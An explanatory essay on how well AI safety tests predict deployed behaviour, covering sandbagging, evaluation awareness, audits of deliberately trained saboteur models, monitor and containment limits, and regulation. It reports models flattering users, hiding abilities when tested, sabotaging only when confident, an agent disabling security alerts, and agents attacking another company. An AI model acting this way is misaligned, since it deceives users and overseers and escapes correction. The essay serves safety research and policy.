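A safety test can fail even when the model doesn't recognise that it is being tested. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it much more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act impulsively and reinforced their negative emotions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

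OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good before release. The company also ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test that specifically measured sycophancy, and it decided that the favourable results outweighed the testers' unease.

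The automated tests lacked content validity because they didn't include the behaviour that went wrong. The A/B test was realistic, since it used real people in real conversations, but it measured whether they liked the model. People often like flattery, at least for a few days, so sycophancy could improve a model's results in the trial.

The same kind of feedback had helped cause the problem, because OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI admitted in its first explanation, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. User approval was a surrogate endpoint, much like the extra heartbeats in the CAST trial. Users usually approve of a good model, but training a model to get more approval can make it worse.

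The programmer Simon Willison had called that first explanation relatively thin, but he welcomed the second, comparing it to a good engineering report on a system failure (Willison, 2025). In the second explanation, OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before releases and treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to stop a release, even when the numbers look good. It also planned to give more weight to testers who try a model by hand, and to let some users volunteer to try new versions early.

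These changes should catch another sycophantic update, but they are less certain to catch a problem that nobody has thought to measure. Deployment simulation might help, because it searches for new kinds of misbehaviour in replies to ordinary users. But mild flattery can look harmless in a single reply, so a human or AI reviewer could overlook it in thousands of them.

OpenAI had a similar problem in 2026 while its staff were trying out a model built for long tasks. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes failures that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to build new tests, added monitoring of whole tasks, and then let a limited group use the model again. Starting with limited internal use was safer than a general release because OpenAI learned about the failures before the public could encounter them, though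 its staff use models differently from most customers.

### What Anthropic says about its own tests

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the danger that its models are misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims the company didn't intend. It lists "Evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe" among the assessment's limitations, along with the possibility that models have stronger hidden abilities than Anthropic thinks.

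A model that detects that it is being tested could hide such abilities by sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly. Business Standard reports that Anthropic thinks a model might do this to improve its chances of release or to reduce the monitoring it faces.

Anthropic says it doesn't want to depend on realistic tests alone. It builds some test scenarios from records of real work inside the company, but it also monitors models while they are in use. The structure of its argument reflects this. Anthropic concludes that a severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour generally, and still unknown to the company, is "very unlikely". It gives four grounds:

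- Experience with its earlier models makes this unlikely.
- Experience with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour makes it somewhat unlikely.
- The way it trained these particular models is somewhat unlikely to have caused it.
- Its tests of the models' alignment make it unlikely.

The conclusion is stated with more confidence than any one of the grounds. That is reasonable if the grounds are largely independent, as when witnesses who haven't spoken to each other agree, but less so if they share a weakness. For example, if Anthropic judged its earlier models partly by tests that those models could recognise as tests, evaluation awareness would weaken both the first and fourth grounds.

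For a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic examined records of safety tests together with the model's internal activity. It judged that in 43 percent of the records the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about how the model's behaviour changed.

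This objection is strong because a reader who knows only that awareness affected 43 percent of the records can't tell whether Mythos 5.2 will behave better or worse in use than in the tests. One way to find out is to tell a model different things about the purpose of a test and record what it does, as Hsu and Arnesen did in their experiment.

In November 2026 Anthropic published a paper on faults in safety testing. According to Business Standard, the paper criticises tests that ask a model single questions and count how often it refuses. A model that refused every question about suicide would score well but would also turn away people who needed help. A model may also refuse a harmful request at first, then agree after several follow-up questions. In one of the paper's examples, a user presents a romance scam as an attempt to find a partner for a recently widowed relative.

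Anthropic recommends simulating whole conversations and failing the model if any of its replies is inappropriate. If each reply has a 1 percent chance of being harmful, independently of the others, about 18 percent of conversations with 20 replies will contain a harmful one.

Deployment simulation tests only one reply at a time, although that reply may come late in a real conversation. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their forecasts. The two companies' findings are compatible. A single reply may be enough to forecast how often ordinary users get harmful replies, while a longer conversation is better for finding out what a persistent user could eventually get from the model.

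The paper also warns that AI models used as judges may overlook harmful information, prefer longer answers, or favour models made by the same company. The last bias could make the misbehaviour rates in OpenAI's study too low, because GPT-5 graded other GPT-5 models.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is an outside assessment of Anthropic's argument, written for METR. The reviewers describe it as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed passages, but the reviewers say that it removed nothing and that they didn't change their conclusions. Reviewers who see only the report can check whether its conclusions follow from the evidence in it, but they would also need the test records and data from real use to check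 whether the tests predicted how the models went on to behave.

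## What a clean test record shows about rare harms

Data from real use can check a safety test only if the harm it tests for sometimes happens. OpenAI could check its forecast that GPT-5.4 would lie about tools because the model did so in about 200 of every 100,000 replies. A test of whether a model would help someone start an epidemic, or would sabotage a company's safety research, may never have real outcomes to compare with.

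### Why the outcome may never appear

The worst harms are rare enough that a developer could release a dangerous model and see nothing go wrong for years. Safeguards also make it harder to tell what a model would have done without them. If a model would write dangerous instructions 100 times a month and a filter blocks 99 of those replies, only one reaches a user. The developer can count the blocked replies, but some people will stop asking once they learn about the filter, and others will reword their requests until they get past it. OpenAI acknowledges that blocking a model's actions limits what the company can learn about how the model would otherwise act.

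Models that do badly enough on the test never reach users. This is range restriction again, but it is harder to avoid than in hiring, because a developer can't responsibly release a model that might help start an epidemic to check whether the test was right.

If the developer adds safeguards before releasing the model and no harm follows, we can't tell from that alone whether the safeguards worked or the test gave a false alarm.

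### What no failures in a million conversations means

If a failure has probability p in each conversation, independently of the others, the chance of seeing it at least once in n conversations is:

P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A test of one million conversations has about a 10 percent chance of finding a failure that occurs once in ten million. A developer would need to test about 30 million conversations to have a 95 percent chance of finding it.

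The same formula shows how common failures could be after a test that found none. If p were 3/n, a test of n conversations would find no failures only about 5 percent of the time, so 3/n is the upper limit on p at 95 percent confidence. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who read reports of operations without complications. The rule works well when n is above 30. After 100 operations without a complication, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 percent.

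A million conversations without a failure give an upper limit of three in a million for the failure rate. If people then have a billion conversations with the model, a rate at that limit would mean 3,000 failures.

People sometimes mistake the limit for an estimate of the true rate. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, guidance from drug regulators applies the rule of three to side effects that appear only after a drug is on sale, and this can make those side effects look more common than they are. For example, a trial of 300 people gives a limit of 1 in 100 for a side effect that none of them had, even if the true rate is 1 in a million.

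When a study reports that a drug had no serious side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for them, and how many patients they followed and for how long. Both questions apply to AI tests. If the model that grades the replies misses half of all failures, the limit doubles from 3/n to 6/n. If a million test conversations come from 1,000 scenarios, and the tested model always behaves the same way in a given scenario, the developer has run 1,000 trials and the limit is three in 1,000. The limit also covers only the conditions in the sample, so a test of short chats doesn't limit the failure rate of an agent that works unsupervised overnight.

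### Lessons from cars and aircraft

Engineers faced this problem long before AI developers did. In 2013, Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculate that self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that they are at least as safe as human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

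Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about four million miles without one would be enough. A company can therefore collect useful evidence about injuries, but not deaths, before it sells the cars.

Aircraft computers have to meet an even stricter standard. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss a requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure.

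They consider someone who starts with no opinion about a program's reliability and then watches it run for t₀ hours without failing. For this person:

P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. To have an even chance of lasting a billion hours, it would first have to run that long without a failure, about 114,000 years on one computer. Engineers who test for much less time must base nearly all their confidence on what they believed beforehand, so they need good evidence for those beliefs.

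Faster computers have since made it possible to run far more tests in simulation. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that this helps but say other doubts then matter more, such as whether the simulation and the method of judging its results can be trusted. The largest errors in OpenAI's deployment simulation, for example, came mostly from faults in the simulation rather than from too few conversations.

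### How far a pass should change someone's mind

Some tests try to identify dangerous models instead of counting failures. How much a pass should reassure people depends on the test's catch rate, the share of dangerous models that fail it. By Bayes' theorem:

P(dangerous given a pass) = d × (1 − c) / [d × (1 − c) + (1 − d) × s]

Here d is the chance that the model was dangerous before the test, c is the catch rate and s is the share of safe models that pass. If 95 percent of safe models pass, the chance that a model is dangerous after passing is:

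| Catch rate | If the chance was 1% before | If the chance was 10% before |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 10% |
| 60% | 0.42% | 4.5% |
| 95% | 0.05% | 0.6% |

If a test's catch rate is 5 percent, a pass doesn't change the estimated risk, because dangerous models pass as often as safe ones. A pass cuts the estimated risk by a little more than half if the catch rate is 60 percent, and about twentyfold if it is 95 percent. When a developer announces a pass without giving the catch rate, the test could be any of these.

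The chance that a model is dangerous before testing matters just as much as the quality of the test. A model that starts with a 10 percent chance of being dangerous and passes the better test is still riskier than one that starts with a 1 percent chance and passes the weaker test.

When dangerous models are rare, most models that fail a test may be safe. If 1 percent of models are dangerous, and a test fails 95 percent of those but also 5 percent of safe models, only about 16 percent of the models that fail would be dangerous. A developer that never releases the models that fail may never find out which results were false alarms.

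### Estimating the catch rate

Software engineers have a similar concept called testability, which is the chance that a program with faults will fail during testing. *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, by Bertolino and Strigini, connects testability to how much people can trust a program after it passes its tests. If testability is high, a clean record is good evidence that the program has no faults.

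To estimate the catch rate directly, a developer would need models it already knows to be dangerous. Few exist, so researchers make their own. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's researchers tested the company's audit on three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and two harmless ones. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model.

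Three successes out of three leave a lot of doubt about the catch rate. An audit that catches only 37 percent of saboteurs would still catch three in a row about 5 percent of the time. With that catch rate and the other figures unchanged, a pass would lower a 1 percent risk only to about 0.7 percent. To show with 95 percent confidence that the catch rate is at least 95 percent, the researchers would have to test 59 such models and catch them all.

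Testing more models of the same kind would not show how well the audit catches models that hide their aims, because these saboteurs were not trained to do so. Treutlein and colleagues therefore conclude only that the audit would probably detect current Claude models that were openly trying to sabotage the company. The catch rate could be much lower for a model that conceals its aims.

In July 2026, Alexa Pan of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, analysed how well the evidence supports such estimates. They are hard to support mainly because a catch rate measured on artificial saboteurs applies to real ones only if both go wrong in similar ways.

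UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested whether three Anthropic models would sabotage research and found no instances. But it warns that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success, and that its method might not catch such a model. The result therefore gives some reassurance about models that would sabotage research readily, but much less about models that would wait for a good opportunity.

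### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

A model can answer a question safely 999 times and dangerously the next time. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this variation to forecast failures that a test didn't find. They estimate each question's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's reply will show the unwanted behaviour, and look at how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of questions.

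They convert each probability p into a score:

score = −log(−log p)

Their method assumes that, among the riskiest questions, the score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of questions. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. In an invented example, the riskiest of 100 questions has a 0.01 percent chance of producing a dangerous reply, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 0.1 percent chance. Extending the line gives:

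| Number of questions | Chance of a dangerous reply to the riskiest question |
|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (tested) | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 0.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 2.1% |

Small risks can also add up over many uses. If 100,000 people each ask a question that has a one in 50,000 chance of producing a dangerous reply, the chance that at least one person gets a dangerous reply is about 86 percent.

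Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72 percent across all combinations of sample sizes. A forecast that is too low gives a developer false confidence. The method's forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

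The average error across all settings was 1.7 powers of ten, or about fiftyfold. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72 percent figure, the other 28 percent were typically wrong by a factor of at least 3,000. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even errors this large were small in absolute terms. But a small probability matters when a model answers billions of questions.

The researchers also forecast how often a model answering multiple-choice questions would choose to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. They varied the instructions a business might give the model, such as to act as a medical assistant. The forecasts were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method. Developers most need forecasts for cases where the model never favoured the bad option during the test, and in those cases the errors were 14 points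 for the forecasts and 18 for the simpler method.

The straight line is an assumption about the tail of the distribution, the rare questions with the highest risk. The largest values in samples from many distributions follow one of three patterns, and the line is straight for only one of them, the Gumbel distribution. Jones and colleagues expect the Gumbel pattern partly by analogy with how language models improve with more training. They describe this as intuition, so the main support for the assumption is that the forecasts often worked.

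Predicting rare harms from a model's answers to the ten riskiest test questions would fail if the model misbehaves only when it sees a particular password. Unless the test happened to include the password, those answers would contain no evidence of what the model does when someone types it.

The method also assumes that the test questions come from the same source as the ones people will ask. In these experiments they did, because a language model wrote both sets, but real attackers change their approach when something fails. The largest simulated deployments were only about a thousand times the size of the tests, so the study doesn't show how well the method would work for billions of questions from real users.

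For failures too rare for deployment simulation, Williams and colleagues suggest testing more of the conversations where failures are likely, then correcting for the oversampling. If one conversation in 1,000 concerns computer security, and the model fails in one in 10,000 of those, the overall rate is one in ten million. A million ordinary conversations would probably contain no failures, but a million about security would contain about 100. Dividing the failure rate among the security conversations by 1,000 gives the overall rate. This works only if the developer knows where failures are likely. If a new model fails mainly in conversations about cooking, testing security conversations will miss most of the failures.

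### Wider safety margins

When engineers can't observe enough failures, they often add a safety margin. They might design a bridge for 40 tonnes even though no lorry that uses it weighs more than 20. An AI developer can similarly set the score that triggers restrictions on a model well below the level thought to be dangerous, or give its testers more time, money and skill than a likely attacker would have.

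Littlewood and Strigini point out that safety margins depend on knowing what stresses a system and on the system responding gradually to that stress. A bridge that holds 40 tonnes will hold 20. Software often doesn't work this way, because an unusual combination of ordinary events can make it fail. For example, a program that handles a million large files may crash on a small one.

A margin is therefore more useful for some dangers than for others. If experienced biologists can't get useful help from a version of a model without safety training, a novice using the public version probably can't either. But a model's good behaviour under extreme pressure doesn't show that it will behave well in a routine task with confusing instructions. Nobody knows how to test behaviour with a margin, the way engineers test a bridge with extra weight. A margin can also be measured on the wrong quantity, as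 with the models that stayed below Apollo Research's warning level on its precursor tests but exceeded the limit on the later ones.

Wider margins also block more safe models. Lowering the permitted score might raise the share of unsafe models a test catches from 60 to 95 percent but reduce the share of safe models that pass from 95 to 50 percent. If a model had a 1 percent chance of being unsafe before the test, its chance of being unsafe after a pass would be 0.1 percent with the lower limit, compared with 0.42 percent with the original one.

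### Evidence about mechanism and containment

A developer can also look for evidence about how a model works, such as what its internal activity represents or how its training shaped it. In ordinary software, the most ambitious evidence of this kind is a mathematical proof that a program has some property. Littlewood and Strigini object that a proof can contain mistakes, and that it applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. In 2011 they complained that nobody was collecting data on how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false. A developer who relies on evidence about how a model works therefore needs a record of how often such evidence has been right, just as Hausman's mechanic needs to have seen which faults cause breakdowns.

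Containment limits the damage a model can do however it behaves, for instance by denying it internet access, requiring a person to approve important actions or having another system monitor it. Developers can test containment much more often than they can observe a disaster. Their records may never include a real attempt by a model to steal data, but testers can stage 1,000 attempts and count how many the monitor stops. OpenAI says that when its auditing agents get a model to misbehave, it can also check whether its safeguards would still detect and contain the failure.

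However, the staged attempts may not resemble the real ones. OpenAI describes an agent that disabled security alerts after a user told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent had applied the instruction to the monitoring notifications too. A tester who staged only deliberate attacks on the monitor could easily miss this kind of failure. Containment also can't prevent harm from answers the developer allows users to receive.

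Adding safeguards helps less if they tend to fail together. Two safeguards that each miss one attempt in 1,000 would together miss one in a million if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini report that when separate teams wrote programs to do the same job, the combined system was more reliable than a single program but much less reliable than independent failures would imply, partly because some inputs are difficult for every team. Two AI monitors with similar training may also miss the same attempts.

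Containment seems better than wider margins for misbehaviour by the model itself, because containment's failure rate is at least partly measurable before release. Wider margins are more useful against human misuse, where testers can outdo likely attackers. Neither approach can show that the failure rate is as low as one in a billion.

When the evidence can't show that a system meets the required level of safety, Littlewood and Strigini say that people can use it with only limited confidence that it is safe enough, decide not to use it, or openly accept a weaker requirement. They consider the last option a social and political decision about acceptable risk. They criticise an aviation standard that, in their view, demanded an extremely low failure rate but allowed certification by a method that couldn't demonstrate it.

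## Whether AI clearance should require predictive validity

Regulators and AI developers already have to decide how much evidence is enough to release a system. Few of their rules mention prediction directly, and most concern how carefully developers run their tests.

### What the rules ask for now

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them for "systemic risk", which includes help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of human control. The law presumes that a model poses such a risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. When Paskov, Berglund and Smith (2024) examined this requirement, the EU was the only jurisdiction that had one, and nobody had set quality standards for the evaluations.

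The EU has since published a Code of Practice. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers can follow it or show in another way that they comply with the Act, and the European Commission was due to start enforcing the rules in August 2026. The code's part on testing, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires evaluations to be reproducible and to have both internal and external validity. Internal validity means a result is accurate within the test, for instance because the sample was large enough and the model hadn't trained on the answers. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) collects practices from psychology, economics and other fields that may help developers meet these standards.

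Under the Code, an evaluation has external validity if its results can stand in for the model's behaviour outside the test. This is similar to predictive validity, but a developer may demonstrate it by documenting the test environment, how varied it is and how it differs from the real world. From such a description, readers can tell that a forecast may be wrong, but not by how much. For example, medical exam questions plainly differ from conversations with patients, but it took a trial with 1,298 people to find out how much that difference mattered.

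Other parts of the Code come closer to a check against outcomes. Developers must allow a safety margin that takes account of the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". They must monitor models after release and revise their reports if something undermines the external validity of their tests. They must also estimate when they will have a model that reaches the next level of risk, a forecast that a regulator could later score. But the Code doesn't require anyone to score this forecast or any other, and it sets no minimum margin for a developer with no record of accuracy.

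American guidance is voluntary. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards institute NIST, introduces a January 2026 draft on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. NIST acknowledges that benchmarks can't meet every objective. According to ANSI (2026), a second NIST draft describes how organisations can build tests around their own objectives instead of using one test for everyone. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post from NIST's AI centre, Keller, Steed and Bergman list as an open question how well evaluations predict risks and impacts after release. A guide from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, doesn't cover the interpretation of results.

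OpenAI promises in its *Preparedness Framework* not to deploy very capable models until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Two levels of capability, High and Critical, trigger specific commitments. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary, points out that the framework doesn't detail the capability tests, so a reader can't judge from it how well those tests would have to predict anything. OpenAI (2026) later published a separate document explaining how its practices fit the EU's Code and California's law on frontier AI, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. Anthropic makes some use of a track record, since its August 2026 Risk Report includes experience with earlier models among the reasons for thinking severe misalignment unlikely.

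### The case for a requirement

The argument for requiring predictive validity runs as follows:

1. Clearance is a decision about how people may use a system, so the evidence for it has to bear on that use.
2. If nobody checks tests against later outcomes, developers can choose tests that flatter their systems.
3. Developers can now check forecasts of common behaviours.
4. So developers should have to make these checks, and clearance should depend on the results.

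Different researchers defend different premises. In support of premise 1, Stanford HAI's policy brief advises policymakers to ask what a developer claims, what it tested and whether the two match. It warns that people already base high-stakes regulation and deployment decisions on questionable readings of benchmark results. Patel and colleagues argue that leaderboards exist to inform deployment, so the best ranking is the one that still holds on tasks outside the leaderboard.

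Mondal and Bhardwaj imagine a company deciding whether to give 5,000 engineers a coding assistant. The seller reports that the assistant scores 89 percent on a coding benchmark and that engineers finish tasks 32 percent faster with it. Neither figure measures whether the code is secure or whether junior engineers are still learning to program.

Premise 1 is hard to dispute, but it isn't enough to establish the conclusion. Evidence can be relevant to a use without any record of predictions. For example, a typing test is relevant to hiring typists even if no one has checked how well its scores predict job performance.

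In *Why AI evals need to reflect the real world*, Chowdhury and Kumar support premise 2 by arguing that leaderboards have encouraged developers to pick favourable tests and train their models to pass them. They cite Devin, a coding agent that had impressive benchmark results but performed unevenly when people tried it. Chowdhury founded a company that builds real-world evaluations, so she would benefit if more developers bought them, but selective reporting is a real risk. Suppose a new model is no better than the last one, and chance decides which scores higher on each of ten benchmarks. The new model will win at least three of them about 95 percent of the time, and its developer can then publish only the results where it won.

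Regulators could deal with some of this by requiring full disclosure. Under the European Commission's Code, developers must report all relevant evaluation results to the EU's AI Office, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each evaluation. This makes it harder to hide a bad result, but developers can still avoid running a test they expect the model to do badly on. Checking results against outcomes would expose a test that makes the model look better than it is, provided the developer doesn't also choose an outcome that is easy to predict. The regulator should therefore choose the outcome, or at least approve it before release.

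OpenAI's deployment simulation supports premise 3 by showing that such checks are possible. But its forecasts before GPT-5.4's release didn't clearly beat the assumption that nothing would change. If clearance had depended on beating that assumption, the method would have failed, even though some of its warnings were right.

A rule can require developers only to check how accurate their forecasts are, or it can also set a minimum accuracy. The three premises strongly support requiring the check. They support a minimum much less strongly, because nobody yet knows how accurate a good method could be.

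### The case against

One objection is that many clearance tests don't try to forecast ordinary use. Testers who follow the Code have to draw out a model's abilities as skilfully as likely attackers would, so the scores needn't correlate with everyday behaviour.

A claim that an AI system can't do something is a prediction that regulators could check. Under the Code, developers generally have to give independent evaluators free access to a model after release, including the version with the fewest safeguards. A regulator could record how many of a developer's claims these evaluators fail to disprove within six months. A developer with 19 of 20 claims not disproved would deserve more trust than one with ten of 20, as long as the evaluators tried equally hard in both cases.

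Another objection is that waiting for outcomes exposes people to harm. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while governments that wait for conclusive data may leave society vulnerable. They don't recommend a policy. The strict version of the requirement fails for severe harms, because nobody could responsibly collect the outcome data.

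The objection is much weaker against checks that use earlier models, a small group of users or staged attacks on a contained system. It also does not justify relying on unchecked tests, because a developer that releases a system after it passes a test of unknown accuracy may expose people to the same harm.

Models also change faster than researchers can validate tests of them. OpenAI accepts that the evidence behind its confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next. If a study takes a year and a developer replaces its model every four months, the results will describe a model three generations old.

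The best reply is to validate the forecasting method instead of each model, because every new release is another chance to test the method. A good track record should still count for less the more a new model differs from earlier ones.

A strict rule could also make people ignore useful warnings. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached this conclusion the night before, from expert assessments and internal tests completed over the previous few days. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) calls this "preliminary evidence" and says it made strengthening the company's monitoring and containment more urgent, as did an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. If OpenAI had first needed to show that the tests predicted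 real cyberattacks, it would have had to ignore the warning for months or years.

This is a good reason not to require predictive validity before restricting a system, but it doesn't justify dropping the requirement for releasing one.

### Restricting on weaker evidence than releasing

Whether a test can justify restricting a system on weaker evidence than it needs to justify a release depends mainly on the cost of each mistake. Let p be the probability that a system is dangerous, H the harm if people use a dangerous system without restrictions, and B the benefit lost if a regulator restricts a safe one. Restricting the system is better on average if:

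p × H > (1 − p) × B

This is equivalent to p > B / (B + H). If the harm would be 99 times the lost benefit, a regulator should restrict any system with more than a 1 percent chance of being dangerous.

Suppose the only available test is poor, and fails half of dangerous systems and a fifth of safe ones. The chance that a system is dangerous would then be:

| Before the test | After failing | After passing |
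|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| 2% | 4.9% | 1.3% |
| 10% | 21.7% | 6.5% |

A system that starts with a 0.5 percent chance of being dangerous should face restrictions if it fails even this poor test. A system that starts at 2 percent is still above the 1 percent limit after passing, so passing doesn't justify releasing it. If a test still passed 80 percent of safe systems, it would have to catch more than about 60 percent of dangerous ones to bring the 2 percent system below the limit. For a system that starts at 10 percent, it would have to catch about 93 percent.

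When a system's possible harm is much larger than the benefit lost by restricting it, a weak test can be enough to justify restricting the system but not releasing it. The EU's Code is consistent with this, since developers who sign it recognise the importance of the precautionary principle when scientific data don't yet permit a complete assessment of a risk.

The asymmetry has limits. If B and H are equal, a regulator should restrict a system only when it is more likely than not to be dangerous, and none of the results in the table would justify a restriction. Weak tests also produce many false alarms. If systems have a 0.5 percent chance of being dangerous before testing, the poor test would fail about 80 safe systems for every dangerous one.

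Regulators can reduce the benefit lost to false alarms by choosing milder restrictions. Suppose the harm would be nine times the benefit lost from a ban. A ban would then be worthwhile only if the chance of danger were above 10 percent. If allowing only vetted users lost a tenth as much benefit and prevented the harm equally well, it would be worthwhile above about 1 percent. Vetting would probably prevent less harm than a ban, so its threshold would be somewhat higher.

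A restriction based on weak evidence should have a date for retesting, because otherwise a restriction prompted by a false alarm could last indefinitely. Retesting also reduces the risk of entrenching measures that don't work.

### Forms a requirement could take

A duty to check forecasts could take several forms, most of them suited to different kinds of harm. The last column of the table lists what a regulator could do if a developer doesn't provide the evidence.

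| Form | What the developer provides | If the evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Published forecasts | Expected rates of named behaviours before release, and measured rates afterwards | The forecast counts as failed, and the next model needs a wider safety margin |
| Staged release | Results from a limited group of users | Access stays at the current stage |
| Expiring validation | New evidence after an important change to the model | The model returns to limited access |
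| Safety case | A reasoned argument that the system is safe for a stated use, with evidence for each step | The developer narrows the use or adds safeguards that make the missing step unnecessary |

**Published forecasts** suit behaviours that are common enough to count. Before release, the developer would record its forecasts and exactly how it will count each behaviour, so that it can't change the definition after seeing the results. The regulator would then check whether the forecasts predicted the results better than the previous model's rates did, because otherwise they add nothing. Developers might forecast high rates for everything to look cautious, but a penalty like the one in OpenAI's study would discourage this.

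A regulator could also ask developers to name results that would count against their tests, as Patel and colleagues do for their own proposal. For example, they predict that at least one of a leaderboard's top three systems will fall out of the top five on new tasks in at least 10 percent of trials. Mondal and Bhardwaj want shared reporting standards like CONSORT, which medical researchers use to report trials. These would make developers easier to compare, although outsiders would still need the data to check the figures.

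Published forecasts don't suit very rare harms such as epidemics, because scoring them would mostly reward developers for the rarity of the harm.

**Staged release** is better for harms that are uncommon but not catastrophic. The European Commission's Code gives examples such as limiting a model to vetted users, expanding access gradually as monitoring results come in, and not publishing the weights at first. If the first users have 100,000 conversations without a serious failure, the rule of three gives an upper limit of three failures in 100,000. A regulator that could tolerate 30 failures might allow another million conversations, but not a billion. The limit applies to later users only if they resemble the early ones, and vetted users may be much less likely to misuse a model.

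A developer should have the study of early users under way before it expands access, as with accelerated approval for drugs. Staged release works only if the developer can reverse each step. Nobody can recall published weights, so a developer should need stronger evidence to publish them than to offer the same model through a service it controls.

**Expiring validation** deals with how quickly models change. Under the Code, developers must update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, will be replaced by a more capable one within a month, or counts as "similarly safe" to an earlier model. They must also update a report if more training, new tools or extra computing power materially changes what a model can do. These are better triggers than a new generation, since a company decides what to call a generation.

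When a developer's own change to a model prompts the update, the developer has to finish the new assessment before releasing the change. When the cause is outside its control, such as a discovery that models can recognise its tests, the developer has a "reasonable amount of time". The model can stay on sale in the meantime unless the developer decides that the risks are no longer acceptable. A stricter rule would set a deadline and reduce access to the model if the developer missed it.

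The exception for "similarly safe" models is open to abuse. To qualify, a model must score no higher than a "safe reference model" on quick benchmarks, apart from minor differences, and there must be no other known reason to think it is riskier. This assumes the benchmarks rank models by risk, which is a claim about predictive validity. A model that was already on the market when the EU published the Code can serve as the reference, even if it never went through the full assessment. Regulators should ask for evidence that these benchmarks track risk before letting developers use them to avoid other tests.

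**Safety cases** are the only one of these forms that can deal with harms too rare to count, because they can combine evidence about capability, likely attackers and containment. The Code already requires something similar. Developers must justify in detail why a model's risks are acceptable and name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. OpenAI wants its automated auditing agents to become a core source of evidence for its safety cases.

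A safety case has the same structure as Kane's argument for a hiring test, and can go wrong at any step. If it depends on four independent claims, each 90 percent likely to be true, there is only a 66 percent chance that all four are true. The people who write it also usually want to release the system. Regulators should therefore have independent experts review each case, and should record which claims later prove false. If a developer has often been wrong about what attackers can do, a regulator has good reason to doubt its next safety case, even if none of its models has yet caused a disaster.

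Under the Code, a developer that searches early and still can't find qualified outside evaluators may go ahead without them, provided it accounts for the extra uncertainty. This seems too generous, because the developer decides how much the missing evidence matters. It would be safer to limit access until someone independent has tested the model, and to have the regulator help find evaluators so that a shortage doesn't block small developers indefinitely.
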